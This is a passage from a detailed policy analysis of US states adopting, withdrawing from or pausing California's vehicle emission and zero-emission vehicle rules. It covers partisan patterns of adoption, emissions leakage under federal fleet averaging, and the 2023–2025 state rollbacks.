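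Other counts depend on which rule the writer means. Ratchet+Wrench's *13 States and D.C. Remain Committed to California Emission Standards* leaves out Pennsylvania and Virginia. It also leaves out Nevada and Minnesota, on the grounds that neither had officially adopted the standards, although both had adopted the earlier standards but not ACC II. Virginia's status was disputed in 2025 because its governor had announced that the state would leave the program.

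Sources can differ even on the count for one rule in one year. The Congressional Research Service reports that when the EPA withdrew the waiver in 2019, fourteen states and the District of Columbia had adopted California's greenhouse gas limits, and twelve of those states had also adopted the ZEV mandate. CARB's tables support only thirteen for the greenhouse gas limits and ten for the ZEV mandate.

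California and the states that joined it accounted for 39.7% of new cars and light trucks registered in 2023, and 25.4% of new heavy vehicles, according to the Congressional Research Service, which took the figures from CARB. In August 2021, CARB had put the market share of states with California's pollutant limits at 36.4%, and of those that also had the ZEV mandate at 30.6%. Four months later the figures were 39.6% and 33.7%. They rose because Nevada and Virginia had joined, though no car sold in either state would have to comply until model year 2025. The percentages therefore measure the market share of states that had adopted the rules, which can be larger than the share the rules cover in a given year.

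The figure for heavy vehicles is less reliable. CALSTART's 27% for eleven states is higher than the 25.4% for all eighteen, so the two must measure different things. CARB's *States that have Adopted California's Vehicle Regulations* (2026) takes its truck shares from a federal table of registered trucks and buses. That table covers vehicles already on the road, including pickups, so 25.4% may not describe new heavy vehicles. CARB's car data also leave out the District of Columbia, which is therefore counted as an adopter but not included in the market share.

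### Who held power when states joined

The next table lists the main adoptions and the party in power at the time. "Split" means each party controlled one chamber of the legislature. Second entries for New York and Massachusetts mark their adoption of the greenhouse gas limits. The table omits the first rules that Vermont, Maine and Pennsylvania adopted in the 1990s and later extended.

| State and year | Route | Governor | Legislature |
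|---|---|---|---|
| New York, 1992 | Agency rule | Mario Cuomo, Democrat | Split |
| Massachusetts, 1992 | Agency rule | William Weld, Republican | Democratic |
| New Jersey, 2004 | Statute | James McGreevey, Democrat | Democratic Assembly, tied Senate |
| Connecticut, 2004 | Statute | John Rowland, Republican | Democratic |
| Washington, 2005 | Statute | Christine Gregoire, Democrat | Democratic |
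| New York, 2005 | Agency rule | George Pataki, Republican | Split |
| Vermont, 2005 | Agency rule | Jim Douglas, Republican | Democratic |
| Maine, 2005 | Agency rule | John Baldacci, Democrat | Democratic |
| Rhode Island, 2005 | Agency rule | Donald Carcieri, Republican | Democratic |
| Massachusetts, 2005 | Agency rule | Mitt Romney, Republican | Democratic |
| Oregon, 2006 | Agency rule | Ted Kulongoski, Democrat | Split |
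| Pennsylvania, 2006 | Agency rule | Ed Rendell, Democrat | Republican |
| Maryland, 2007 | Statute | Martin O'Malley, Democrat | Democratic |
| New Mexico, 2007 (later dropped) | Agency rule | Bill Richardson, Democrat | Democratic |
| Arizona, 2008 (repealed) | Governor's order, then agency rule | Janet Napolitano, Democrat | Republican |
| Florida, 2008 (repealed) | Governor's order, then agency rule | Charlie Crist, Republican | Republican |
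| Delaware, 2010 | Agency rule | Jack Markell, Democrat | Democratic |
| Colorado, 2018 | Governor's order, then agency rule | John Hickenlooper, Democrat | Split |
| Virginia, 2021 | Statute | Ralph Northam, Democrat | Democratic |
| Minnesota, 2021 | Agency rule | Tim Walz, Democrat | Split |
| Nevada, 2021 | Agency rule | Steve Sisolak, Democrat | Democratic |
| New Mexico, 2022 | Agency rule | Michelle Lujan Grisham, Democrat | Democratic |

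Seven of the sixteen adoptions before 2010 happened under Republican governors, but none of the five since 2018 did. The later sample is small, and if each of those five adoptions had had the earlier seven-in-sixteen chance of a Republican governor, all five would still have happened under Democratic governors about 6% of the time.

The legislatures changed less, since even in the 2000s none under full Republican control passed any of the statutes in the table. The three adoptions in states with Republican legislatures, in Pennsylvania, Arizona and Florida, all came through agencies. Arizona's and Florida's did not last, and Pennsylvania's left out the ZEV mandate. An agency rule lets a governor join, and the next governor leave, without persuading lawmakers.

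The change among governors may partly reflect who gets elected. Romney, Pataki, Rowland, Douglas and Carcieri all governed states that voted Democratic for president, and fewer Republicans do so now. Those who remained did not all oppose California's rules. Massachusetts adopted ACT in 2021 under Charlie Baker, and Vermont adopted ACC II in 2022 under Phil Scott, both Republicans with Democratic legislatures. The table doesn't include those decisions because both states had joined long before. It also omits states that considered joining but declined, so it doesn't show how likely a governor of either party was to join.

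All seventeen joining states on the 2025 list voted for Joe Biden in 2020, and none of the 25 states that Donald Trump carried was on it. Biden also carried California and seven states that were not on the list: Arizona, Georgia, Hawaii, Illinois, Michigan, New Hampshire and Wisconsin.

### Smog, factories and electric cars

Air quality only partly explains which states joined. Section 177 exists to help states with dirty air, and in the 1990s many of the smoggiest states joined or at least pledged to. But Vermont joined early despite having some of the cleanest air in the country. Texas and Utah never joined, and Arizona left, although Houston, Dallas, Phoenix and Salt Lake City have had serious ozone problems for years. Greenhouse gases further weaken the link between a state's air quality and its reason to join, since a ton of carbon dioxide from a car in Vermont does the same harm as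 one from a car in Texas.

Vehicle manufacturing is a better explanation, but it doesn't account for every state that hasn't joined. Michigan has never joined, though it often elects Democrats, and neither have Ohio, Indiana, Kentucky, Tennessee and Alabama, which all have large car plants. Wyoming, Idaho, Montana and the Dakotas haven't joined either, and they have no car industry to protect. Something else must keep them out, and it could be keeping out some of the car-making states as well.

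A zero emission vehicle mandate is unusual among state laws because most of the companies it regulates are based outside the state. In *Determinants of States' Adoption of a Zero Emission Vehicle Mandate*, Graham, Siddikki and colleagues (2015) found that interest groups inside a state had less influence on whether it adopted the mandate than other political and policy variables did. The summary of their results gives no effect sizes, and the work predates the adoptions since 2018. The finding fits the record of car dealers, who are present in every state and often well connected. Minnesota's dealers challenged that state's rule in court and lost.

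Electric vehicles are also more common in states with more policies that favor them. Brookings' *States at the wheel* (2026) scored each state on thirteen such policies, including rebates, chargers and ZEV mandates. States scoring 9 or more averaged 17 electric vehicles per 1,000 registered vehicles, against 4 per 1,000 in states scoring 2 or less. Six states scored zero: Indiana, Ohio, Nebraska, Montana, Louisiana and South Dakota.

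Demand for electric cars might lead a state to adopt the mandate, or the mandate might bring more electric cars to the state. Richer and more urban states may also be more likely to have both. The Brookings scores can't separate these possibilities because they record only whether a state had adopted a policy, not how strong it was or whether the state enforced it. The timing of adoption is better evidence, because hardly anyone could buy an electric car when eleven states adopted the greenhouse gas standards between 2004 and 2007. Existing demand therefore cannot explain those adoptions. Demand also hasn't led Hawaii to join, though electric cars are common there.

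### Sales mandates and climate politics

The partisan split may reflect a change in California's rules rather than in the parties. Tailpipe limits make gasoline cars cleaner, while ACC II would eventually end sales of new ones. Apadula suggests that the 100% requirement for 2035 likely explains the recent bills against California's standards. Earlier state decisions give this some support. Pennsylvania left out the ZEV mandate, Maine singled it out for extra scrutiny, and Arizona's agency cited it as a reason for repeal.

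ACC II's electric-car quotas cannot be the whole explanation, because new adoptions had already become exclusively Democratic between 2018 and 2021, before ACC II existed. Republican governors in Connecticut and Rhode Island had accepted the ZEV mandate along with the greenhouse gas limits in the 2000s, when the mandate was much weaker. If the quotas were the only obstacle, some Republican states could have adopted only the pollutant limits, as Pennsylvania did, but none has done so since 2008.

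In both main waves of adoption, a Republican administration in Washington resisted stricter greenhouse gas limits on cars, and states joined California to get around it. Three Republican governors, Pataki, Romney and Crist, did this under Bush, but no Republican governor brought in a new state to get around Trump. Climate change had become much more partisan in the meantime, which seems the most likely reason for the difference. The declining number of Republican governors in Democratic states or the steeper quotas that were widely expected could also explain it.

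Adoption of other state policies also came to follow party lines. DellaVigna and Kim (2025), in *Policy Diffusion and Polarization across U.S. States*, collected adoption dates for 602 policies from the 1950s to 2020, on subjects including abortion, guns, taxes and education. For each decade, they estimated what predicted whether a state without a policy would adopt it in a given year.

They did this by looking at which states had already adopted the policy. For geography, they took the 15 or so states closest to the undecided one and scored, from -1 to +1, whether more or fewer of them had adopted it than chance would produce. If 16 states have the policy, the score is 0.01 when 5 of them are among the 15 closest and 0.998 when 10 are. They built similar scores for states alike in population and economy, states with similar Republican vote shares, and states controlled by the same party,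 where control means holding the governorship and both legislative chambers.

Geographic closeness mattered about as much in the 2010s (a coefficient of 0.42) as in the 1970s (0.36). The coefficient for similar vote shares rose from 0.07 in the 1980s to 0.24 in the 1990s and 0.48 in the 2010s. Party control was an inconsistent predictor until the 1990s, but by the 2010s it was the strongest of all, at 0.64. In this logit model, a coefficient of 0.64 means that moving the party-control score from 0 to 1 multiplies the odds of adoption by e^0.64, or about 1.9. That would raise a 5% chance of adopting a policy in a given year to about 9%.

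DellaVigna and Kim tested whether the parties are merely following voters who have themselves moved apart. When they controlled for migration between states and survey measures of voters' policy views, the coefficient for vote share fell by nearly a third, but the one for party control hardly changed. They also found that in the last two decades, states that went from divided government to control by one party became more likely to pass laws associated with that party, with no change for bipartisan laws. In earlier decades the switch had no detectable effect.

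They then simulated the spread of an imaginary policy that California introduces in 2000. With the coefficients from the 1990s, the policy spreads through the West, to politically similar states in the Northeast and to some demographically similar states such as Florida. With those from the 2010s, it concentrates in the Northeast, Oregon and Washington, while Utah and Arizona become less likely to adopt it. That is close to what happened to California's car standards. In 2007 the governors of Florida, Utah and Arizona were all planning to join, but by 2012 all three states had dropped those plans.

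The resemblance is only suggestive. DellaVigna and Kim present most of their results as descriptive rather than causal, and their data exclude repeals, which were a large part of what happened in Arizona and Florida. An average over 602 policies also cannot show why any one of them spread as it did. Still, the resemblance makes an explanation specific to cars less necessary. If party control came to matter for state policy in general, California's standards would probably have divided the states even without a ZEV mandate.

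Their example of Medicaid, the public health insurance program for people with low incomes, resembles the smog puzzle. Under the Affordable Care Act of 2010, the federal government offered to pay almost the entire cost of expanding the program in each state. Republican-voting states had more residents who would benefit, yet they adopted the expansion later or not at all. When Medicaid began in the 1960s on fairly similar terms, a state's politics did not predict when it joined.

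Some states have since prohibited joining. Apadula lists a Kentucky law that bars state agencies from adopting vehicle emission standards identical to California's. Section 177 lets states adopt only identical standards, so the law leaves Kentucky's regulators with just the federal ones. In Wyoming, where fossil fuels support much of the economy, lawmakers introduced but did not pass a resolution in favor of ending sales of new electric cars by 2035, when ACC II would end sales of new gasoline cars.

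## What the joining states changed beyond their own borders

California and the joining states, with about 40% of the country's new car sales, can change the cars sold elsewhere in two ways, both of which have happened. The federal government can adopt California's rule for the whole country, or manufacturers can decide that building one vehicle for every state is cheaper than building two. But federal law regulates the average fuel economy of all the cars a manufacturer sells nationwide, so selling more efficient cars in the joining states can let it sell less efficient ones elsewhere. This could cancel most of the joining states' cuts in greenhouse gas emissions.

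### Federal standards that began in California

The D.C. Circuit wrote in 1979 that the first federal emission standards were "largely borrowed from California". Judge Beryl Howell of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia repeated the point in 2026 in *California v. United States Environmental Protection Agency*, and added the example of onboard diagnostics. California required these systems in new cars in 1988, two years before Congress required them nationwide.

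The joining states played no part in either case, since none of them yet applied California's standards. Their influence first appears in the National LEV agreement of the late 1990s, which is the best example of manufacturers choosing to build cars to one standard for nearly the whole market.

The largest case of federal borrowing came in May 2009. By then, fourteen states, counting California, had approved California's greenhouse gas limits, and carmakers were challenging the limits in court. The Obama administration negotiated a settlement under which, according to the Congressional Research Service, the EPA would grant California its waiver, California would treat cars that met the federal greenhouse gas limits as meeting its own, and the carmakers would drop their suit. Federal agencies then issued national limits that matched California's goals, in 2010 for model years 2012 to 2016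 and in 2012 for model years 2017 to 2025. A carmaker could now satisfy the EPA, the federal fuel economy program and California with a single fleet, and buyers in Texas and Ohio got cars designed to roughly the limits California had wanted.

It is harder to say how much the joining states contributed. The Congressional Research Service names only the federal government, the carmakers and California as parties to the agreement. *Unintended Consequences from Nested State & Federal Regulations* (Goulder, Jacobsen and van Benthem, 2009) describes a bargain with all fourteen states, which agreed to stop pursuing their own limits. The joining states had little to concede legally, since California controlled the standards, but they added market share. California alone had about 11% of national car sales, and the fourteen states together had 37%, enough to make a separate fleet average a serious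 cost to carmakers rather than a nuisance.

The federal government also had other reasons to act. In 2007, in a case led by Massachusetts, the Supreme Court ruled that the EPA could regulate greenhouse gases from cars and had to either decide whether they endangered the public or explain why it would not. Congress ordered higher fuel economy standards the same year. Some tightening was therefore likely under a new president even if no state had copied California. The joining states probably made carmakers more willing to settle, and California's rule gave the negotiators a target. But carmakers' wish for a single standard doesn't always favor the stricter one, as the federal preemption of state standards in 1967 showed.

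### How a national average can undo a state's cuts

Suppose a manufacturer only just meets the federal average, and a group of states then imposes a stricter average on cars sold there. The manufacturer sells more efficient cars in those states, which makes its national average better than federal law requires. It can then sell more large and powerful cars in the other states and still comply with federal law, an effect economists call leakage.

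Suppose the national average is fixed at 250 grams of carbon dioxide per mile, and every state starts at that level. If a group of states with 40% of sales cuts its own average by 10 grams, to 240, that would take 0.4 × 10 = 4 grams off the national figure. The remaining states, with 60% of sales, can then rise by 4 ÷ 0.6, or about 6.7 grams, to 256.7. If they do, the national average is 0.4 × 240 + 0.6 × 256.7, which is 250 again, and the states in the group have paid for more efficient cars without reducing the country's emissions.

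Of California's rules, the greenhouse gas limits were the most exposed to leakage, because carbon dioxide has the same effect wherever it is emitted. A state would gain nothing from these limits if the dirtier cars went to other states, though smog rules would still give it cleaner air.

### How much would have leaked

Goulder and his two coauthors simulated the car market from 2009 to 2020 with California's greenhouse gas limits in force in states with 41.5% of sales. These were the fourteen states plus Illinois and Delaware, which had also planned to adopt the limits. In the model, seven manufacturers or groups of manufacturers set prices and fuel economy to maximize profit. They set them separately for the adopting states and the rest of the country, and must meet both the state and federal limits. They can also pay for research that makes fuel savings cheaper everywhere. Households choose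 between new and used cars, and keep old cars longer when new ones become more expensive.

In the first year, new cars in the adopting states used 126.9 million gallons less gasoline than they would have without the limits, a cut of 8.6%. New cars in the other states used 90.5 million gallons more, and used cars 10.9 million more. These increases offset about 80% of the original cut, leaving a national saving of 25.5 million gallons. Over the whole period, this leakage averaged about 70%, nearly all of it through new cars in other states. Each gallon saved cost $7.77, against $4.52 for a federal increase that saved the same amount of gasoline. *Unintended consequences from nested state and federal regulations* (2012), the journal version, concludes that counting the leakage roughly doubles the cost of each ton of emissions avoided.

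Supporters of the limits had hoped that research prompted by California would improve cars everywhere. In the simulation, it added 1.2 miles per gallon to compact cars in both groups of states by 2020. But better technology also made the federal average easier to meet, so manufacturers sold more large vehicles. Goulder and colleagues assumed that 40% of each improvement in fuel economy came from research that could spread in this way. Raising that share to 75% barely reduced the leakage, which nearly vanished only above 95%, far beyond what the engineering evidence supports.

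The 2009 agreement replaced the separate state limits before anyone could check these estimates against real sales. The assumption that manufacturers can vary a car's fuel economy by the state where they sell it is particularly doubtful. *Unintended Consequences Of Nested State & Federal Regulations*, the economists' slides from a July 2009 talk, attributes 76.7 million of the 90.5 million gallon first-year increase in the other states to lower fuel economy of individual models. Most of the leakage therefore depends on carmakers selling less efficient versions of their models outside the adopting states. If they built one version for the whole country, as they largely did under the National LEV program, this part of the leakage would disappear. They could still shift sales toward larger models in the other states, so some leakage would remain, but the simulation doesn't estimate how much.

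A second, less important doubt is whether the federal standard was holding manufacturers back considerably in 2009, as the model assumes. Other research from the time suggested that it hardly constrained them. But when Goulder and colleagues assumed that the standard had only just begun to bind, leakage over the whole period fell only from 70.1% to 68.9%, because the standard was due to rise steeply anyway.

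### When leakage shrinks

Leakage falls as more states adopt the limits, because manufacturers have fewer places left to sell their less fuel-efficient cars and must cut prices further to find buyers. The slides give estimates for four sizes of adopting group, with gasoline use in billions of gallons over the twelve years.

| Adopting states' share of US car sales | Change in their gasoline use | Change in other states | National change | Cost per gallon saved |
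|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11.1% (California alone) | −2.6 | +1.8 | −0.8 | $9.67 |
| 41.5% | −9.6 | +5.5 | −4.0 | $7.77 |
| 70% | −17.4 | +5.8 | −11.7 | $4.86 |
| 100% | −27.4 | – | −27.4 | $2.99 |

This is the clearest estimate of what the joining states add to California. They raise the group's market share less than fourfold but the national saving fivefold. Even with a 41.5% share, more than half of the group's savings leak to other states. If the federal government instead raised its own standard by as many miles per gallon as the state limits required, the national saving would be 19.8 billion gallons, according to the slides. (The working paper's text gives 9.8 billion, but only the larger figure fits the cost in the slides.) So if the state limits helped bring about the 2009 agreement, California and the joining states achieved far more by trading those limits for a stricter federal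 standard than they could have by enforcing them.

Stricter state limits also reduce the percentage that leaks. At a constant 24.4 miles per gallon, about 80% leaks in the first year, compared with about 55% at 30 miles per gallon. At the higher level, some manufacturers improve their cars in the adopting states so much that the federal average no longer constrains them, so they have no reason to change what they sell elsewhere. The same is true of a manufacturer that beat the federal average from the start.

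In later work with Robert Stavins, Goulder concludes that the problem usually disappears if the federal government puts a price on emissions or doesn't let manufacturers average across states. For example, if the federal average left out cars sold in the joining states, manufacturers couldn't use those cars to offset higher-emitting ones sold elsewhere. Leakage into used cars is harder to prevent. Even if the limits applied nationwide, it would offset 24% to 39% of the savings, because people would keep their old cars longer.

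### Whether the ZEV mandate tightened federal standards

The same reasoning seems to count against the ZEV mandate. Every electric car that a manufacturer sells in New York improves its national average and lets it sell less efficient gasoline cars in Georgia. When the EPA checks compliance, it also ignores emissions from the power stations that charge electric cars, so the mandate could raise total emissions slightly.

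Linn (2023), in *Emissions Standards and Electric Vehicle Targets for Passenger Vehicles*, argues that this reasoning overlooks the order in which governments act. California set its ZEV requirements through model year 2025 about a decade before the federal agencies finalized their standards for that year. When those agencies weigh a stricter standard, they take the electric cars that California already requires as given. They don't count the cost of those cars against the federal standard, even though the cars help manufacturers meet it. This lowers the estimated cost of a stricter standard and may make the agencies more willing to adopt it.

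Linn built a model of the new car market from a survey of 1.5 million buyers between 2010 and 2018. If federal standards stay fixed, the ZEV mandate costs at least $15,000 for each additional plug-in car (an electric car or plug-in hybrid) and does not reduce national emissions. The result changes if the mandate leads to stricter federal standards. In *Can State-Level Regulations Help Reduce National Emissions from Passenger Vehicles?*, a summary for general readers, Linn estimates that increasing California's credit requirement from 10% to 22% would raise the net benefit of replacing the 2016 federal standards with the 2022 standards from $9 billion to $22 billion. If the mandate caused the agencies to tighten their standards by 15%, it would cut emissions for $50 to $100 a ton, which is comparable to common estimates of the damage a ton does.

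The weak point in Linn's argument is the assumption that federal agencies pick the standard with the largest net benefit, though Linn acknowledges that they may weigh other things. The history of the 2025 standards suggests that politics matters a great deal. The Obama administration set them in 2012, the Trump administration weakened them by about 15% in 2020, and the Biden administration tightened them again in 2021. California's ZEV requirements for 2025 didn't change over that period, although the EPA had withdrawn the waiver for them before the 2020 decision. The ZEV mandate may have helped an administration that already wanted strict standards justify them, but it couldn't make a reluctant one adopt them.

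If Linn is right, the joining states matter here too, because each one adds to the number of electric cars that federal agencies assume when setting standards. But this holds only if the federal government keeps setting them. In 2025 the EPA proposed to reconsider its greenhouse gas standards for vehicles and the scientific finding behind them. *Comment on the Reconsideration of 2009 Endangerment Finding* (Linn, Leard and colleagues, 2025) addresses that proposal. Without a binding federal average, the ZEV mandate would have no federal standard to tighten, but the joining states' cuts would also no longer be offset by higher-emitting new cars sold in other states.

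### Electric cars that counted in another state

For years a joining state could have a zero-emission vehicle (ZEV) mandate but few ZEV sales. Compliance is measured in credits, and under the rules that applied from 2018, electric cars with a longer range earned more credits. For example, a 2022 Nissan Leaf with a 149-mile range earned 1.99 credits, and a Tesla Model 3 with a 272-mile range earned 3.22. The 22% requirement for 2025 was a ratio of credits to sales, so a manufacturer whose electric cars earned two credits each could meet it if those cars made up 11% of its sales.

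Until 2018, Linn notes, manufacturers could also use credits earned in one state to meet requirements in another. For example, a company that sold 50,000 cars a year in New York and owed credits equal to 10% of them would need 5,000 credits. If each of its electric cars earned three credits, it would have to sell about 1,670 of them in New York. With transfers, it could instead use credits from electric cars sold in California, where buyers were easier to find, and sell no electric cars in New York.

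Sales in 2018 fit that account. Plug-in cars made up about 7% of new cars in California, 2% in the other states that Linn counts as having the mandate, and 1% in the rest of the country. But the gap between California and the other mandate states doesn't measure the effect of the transfers, because Linn's group includes Delaware, Pennsylvania and Washington, which didn't apply the mandate that year, and because California's buyers were already keener on plug-in cars. The transfers clearly removed the legal pressure to sell electric cars in the joining states, but it is unknown how many more those states would have had without them.

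### How much the mandate raised electric car sales

States with the mandate, including California, had about a third of the country's new car sales and nearly three quarters of its plug-in sales when Linn wrote. A new car sold there was thus about six times as likely to be a plug-in as one sold elsewhere. That ratio is weak evidence of the mandate's own effect, because these states differ from the others in several ways that also raise electric car sales.

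Taste is one difference between car buyers in California and those in other states. Ordinary hybrids, which have no plug, were also more popular in California in 2018, though they earned no ZEV credits. Linn estimates that California's buyers would value a plug-in car more than other buyers would, even if it matched a gasoline car on price, fuel costs and performance, and that richer households would value one more than poorer households would.

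Other policies also encourage people to buy electric cars. California let electric cars use carpool lanes, and Avis, Li and Springel (2025), in *Beyond the Early Era of EVs*, used the gradual opening of those lanes between 2012 and 2024 to isolate the effect. They found that access significantly increased electric car purchases, most of all in richer neighborhoods and in congested areas with long commutes. UC Davis (2025) cites research suggesting that up to 30% of buyers of zero-emission vehicles would not have bought one without the federal tax incentive, depending on how manufacturers adjusted their prices. Because that incentive applied in every state, it helps explain national sales more than the differences between states.

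California's own regulators have not separated these causes well. Legal Planet's *How Much Credit Can California Take for the Electric Vehicle Revolution?* (2023) describes a 2021 report in which the State Auditor criticized CARB for doing too little to measure what each of its transportation programs achieved. Comparing states before and after they joined wouldn't separate the causes for the years before 2018, because manufacturers could meet those states' mandates with cars sold elsewhere.

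There is better evidence that the mandate moved money toward electric cars. Manufacturers that fell short of their requirement could buy credits from those with a surplus. Linn estimates that in 2018 these credits were worth about $6,000 for each car Tesla sold. Tesla also sold cars in states that hadn't joined, so some of the benefit may have reached buyers there. How much depends on what Tesla would have built and charged without the money, which Linn's figure doesn't measure.

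Electric cars also leave California secondhand. About a quarter of a million zero-emission vehicles first sold there are now in use in other states, according to UC Davis, and some of their first buyers received state subsidies. The researchers expect more to leave if other states offer no incentives for new electric vehicles. These used cars make electric driving more accessible to people in states that never joined, though some of the cars would have been on the road without the mandate.

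## States that withdrew from or paused the rules

Between 2023 and 2025, at least ten joining states backed away from California's newest car and truck rules. Connecticut, Maine, Virginia and Delaware refused or abandoned ACC II. Maryland, Massachusetts, Vermont, Oregon, New York and Washington kept their rules but temporarily eased or suspended the sales quotas. The states took five different kinds of action, though news reports often describe them all as pausing or withdrawing.

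A state can decline California's next rule, as Connecticut did in 2023. It can repeal a rule, as Florida did in 2012, but bringing the rule back would require a new regulation and another two-year notice period. It can let a rule expire, which is how Virginia's governor described his state's exit in 2024. It can delay the start so that manufacturers have no obligations for the first model years, as two Oregon legislators proposed for trucks in 2025. Washington did something similar that June. Or it can leave the rule in force and promise not to penalize manufacturers that miss the quota, as Vermont did in May 2025.

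Even the trade press confuses delaying a rule with suspending its penalties. CCJ's *Vermont, Oregon pause adoption of California emission regs* describes Maryland as delaying ACT from 2027 to 2029. Maryland's governor kept the 2027 start date but told his environment department not to seek penalties for the first year or, under certain conditions, the second. Truck makers there still have a quota for model year 2027 but pay no penalty for missing it.

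When a state declines a new California rule, its old one usually expires too. California's ZEV mandate for model year 2026 is part of ACC II, so a state that has adopted only the earlier mandate stops matching California's rules that model year.

### Connecticut, Maine and Virginia

Connecticut's Democratic governor, Ned Lamont, proposed adopting ACC II in 2023. The regulation needed approval from a legislative committee with equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans, and some of the Democrats had doubts about charging and cost. Lamont withdrew it in late November, the day before the committee was due to vote, because he didn't have the votes.

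Maine citizens petitioned for the state to adopt ACC II for model years 2027 through 2032, the same span that Colorado and Delaware chose. Maine Department of Environmental Protection's *Chapter 127-A Basis Statement and Response to Comments* (2024) dates the petition to May 23, 2023. The Board of Environmental Protection voted four to two against the proposal on March 20, 2024. Board members who opposed it raised concerns about charging and cost, and some thought the legislature should make a decision of this size. Even if the board had approved the proposal, the two-year notice period would probably have delayed the start to model year 2028.

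Virginia's withdrawal is legally disputed. On June 5, 2024, Governor Glenn Youngkin, a Republican, announced that the state would leave California's program at the end of the year, when he said the earlier rules expired. He objected to unelected officials in California deciding what Virginians could buy. Attorney General Jason Miyares, also a Republican, issued an opinion that Virginia law did not require the state to follow ACC II.

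Democrats and environmental groups answered that the legislature had settled the matter in 2021 by directing the state's air board to run a program for model year 2025 and later. Bills to repeal that law had failed, and a governor cannot repeal a statute by announcement. Miyares had a point about the regulations, since Virginia had copied only the earlier rules, and Section 177 did not let it apply them to later model years once California had replaced them. Whether the air board had a duty to adopt the next version is a separate question, which remains open. If Youngkin was right, Virginia's mandate ended partway through model year 2025, the first it covered. He left office in January 2026, and the dispute matters little in practice while the ACC II waiver remains revoked.

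### A Democrat reverses a Democrat in Delaware

Delaware adopted ACC II in November 2023 under Governor John Carney, after nearly two years of work and thousands of written comments, most of them hostile. In spring 2025, about three months into his term, Carney's successor, Matt Meyer, promised to scrap it. "I'm not a strong believer in government mandates on consumers," Meyer said in WHYY's *Delaware Gov. Meyer says he will eliminate state's 'electric vehicle mandate'*.

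Both men are Democrats, and Democrats in the state House had just blocked a Republican bill to end the mandate. Meyer said he liked electric cars and that buyers should decide for themselves. Unlike governors elsewhere, he did not cite shortages or tariffs. Electric vehicles made up 12% of new registrations in Delaware in 2024, up from 2% in 2020, but the quota for model year 2027 was 43%.

Meyer had not carried out the repeal a year later. The regulation was still in the state's code, according to a March 2026 update from Delaware House Republicans, *What's the Status of Delaware's Zero Emission Vehicle Mandate?* Officials regarded it as unenforceable because of Congress's action and had told dealers that they need not comply. They said they would consider revising it if California and its allies won their lawsuit. Because of the revocation, Delaware had avoided the hearings and public comments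 that a repeal would probably have required.

### Rationed diesel trucks

ACT started in five joining states in model year 2025 and had problems sooner than the car rules did. Because its quota is a share of sales, a manufacturer can comply by selling more electric trucks, buying credits, or selling fewer diesel trucks. If the quota is 10% and a company can find buyers for only 5 electric trucks, it can comply without credits by selling no more than 45 diesel trucks, for a total of 50.

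Some truck makers applied this arithmetic to their dealers, a practice called ratioing. The Vermont Agency of Natural Resources' *Agency of Natural Resources Responses to Questions* (2025) reports that officials in Massachusetts, New York and Oregon had seen it. Two dealers from New York and Massachusetts told Vermont legislators that they had to sell or order an electric truck before they could sell any diesel ones. The Second Circuit had held in the 1990s that a ZEV quota does not limit sales of other vehicles, but truck makers were now restricting diesel sales.

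Whether manufacturers had to impose requirements on dealers is disputed. The Washington Department of Ecology maintains that there were "plenty of credits to go around" and that some manufacturers imposed the requirements instead of using the credits. Either way, a fleet owner who couldn't get a diesel truck was likely to blame the state.

By April 2025, legislators in Massachusetts, New Jersey, New York, Oregon and Washington were considering bills to repeal or delay ACT (Lee, 2025, *States think twice about adopting California's clean truck rule*). A similar bill had died in committee in New Mexico. Oregon's bill had bipartisan support but also died in committee (Portland Mercury, 2025, *After Manufacturer Backlash, DEQ Delays Clean Truck Rule*). Governors and their agencies then issued orders that did much of what the bills had proposed.

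### Four states act before the Senate votes

Maryland acted first, on April 4, 2025. Governor Wes Moore, a Democrat, cited manufacturers' warnings that they couldn't meet the quotas, President Trump's tariffs and frozen federal money for chargers. His order, State of Maryland's *Ensuring Success with Advanced Clean Cars II and Advanced Clean Trucks* (2025), rules out ACT penalties for model year 2027, and for 2028 unless the environment department publishes an overdue study of what electric trucks will need. The order grants similar relief from the car rule for both years, with an exception tied to voluntary agreements with manufacturers, according to Transport Topics' *Massachusetts, Maryland Tap Brakes on Clean Trucks Enforcement*.

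Massachusetts followed on April 14, but only for trucks. The administration of Governor Maura Healey, a Democrat, offered relief for model years 2025 and 2026 to manufacturers that kept supplying diesel trucks to distributors who wanted them. The condition was meant to discourage ratioing, the practice of making diesel truck sales conditional on electric truck sales.

On May 13, Vermont's Republican governor, Phil Scott, suspended penalties under ACC II, ACT and the Omnibus low-NOx rule until the end of 2026. He cited insufficient charging, immature heavy-duty technology, tariffs and manufacturers' rationing of gasoline and diesel vehicles in *Executive Order No. 10-50 (No. 04-25)*, published in Vermont Statutes Online. Manufacturers lose the relief if they ration gasoline or diesel vehicles, and they must report each year on how they promote electric vehicles.

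Two of Scott's reasons were weak as applied to cars. His own environment agency knew of no carmaker that was rationing gasoline cars in Vermont, though at least one had threatened to. The agency also thought public charging was keeping pace with demand. In *House Transportation Testimony*, agency officials Ritzer and Stevens (2025) had shown legislators that Vermont had 56 mid-speed charging plugs per 1,000 electric vehicles, against a recommended 40, and 11 fast ones, against a recommended 3.4. Asked about the contradiction, the state's natural resources secretary, Julie Moore, said the order reflected the governor's experience finding chargers for his own electric pickup, according to Inside Climate News' *Vermont's Governor Delays Electric Car Mandates, Part of State's Climate Plan*. The agency had a stronger case for concern about future charging, because federal money for chargers had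 stopped and more than half of Vermont homes weren't ready for a mid-speed home charger.

On May 15, Oregon's environment agency suspended penalties under the Advanced Clean Trucks (ACT) rule for model years 2025 and 2026. Governor Tina Kotek, a Democrat, had asked it in March to accommodate the manufacturers. FleetOwner's *CARB states are getting cold feet, delaying ACT* (2025) quotes the agency's director, Leah Feldon, as writing that manufacturers had helped develop the rule and now found it too difficult. She added that some were limiting diesel sales to comply, which left many kinds of buyers short of trucks. Environmental groups blamed the manufacturers' reluctance to invest in cleaner technology, according to Transport Topics' *Oregon Delays Enforcement of Advanced Clean Trucks Rule*.

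Eight states had refused, abandoned or softened a California rule before the Senate voted on May 22, 2025, to revoke the waivers. Six of the eight had Democratic governors, so party explains which states hesitated less well than it explains which states adopted the rules.

Congress may still have influenced the last few decisions. The House had already voted when Vermont and Oregon acted, and *Overview of E.O. 04-25* (Moore, 2025) lists possible action in Congress among the uncertainties the Vermont order was meant to address. But Connecticut and Maine had declined ACC II more than a year earlier, under a president who supported it.

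### After the vote

Within days of the Senate vote, Massachusetts extended its relief to cars. MassDEP (2025), the state's environment agency, called this a two-year pause for model years 2026 and 2027, though manufacturers could still earn credits and carry them forward. New York had eased compliance with ACC II and ACT by June 2. In *NYS Department of Environmental Conservation Pauses Penalties on Zero Emission Vehicle Sales* (2025), the business lobby NFIB attributes New York's decision to the action in Congress.

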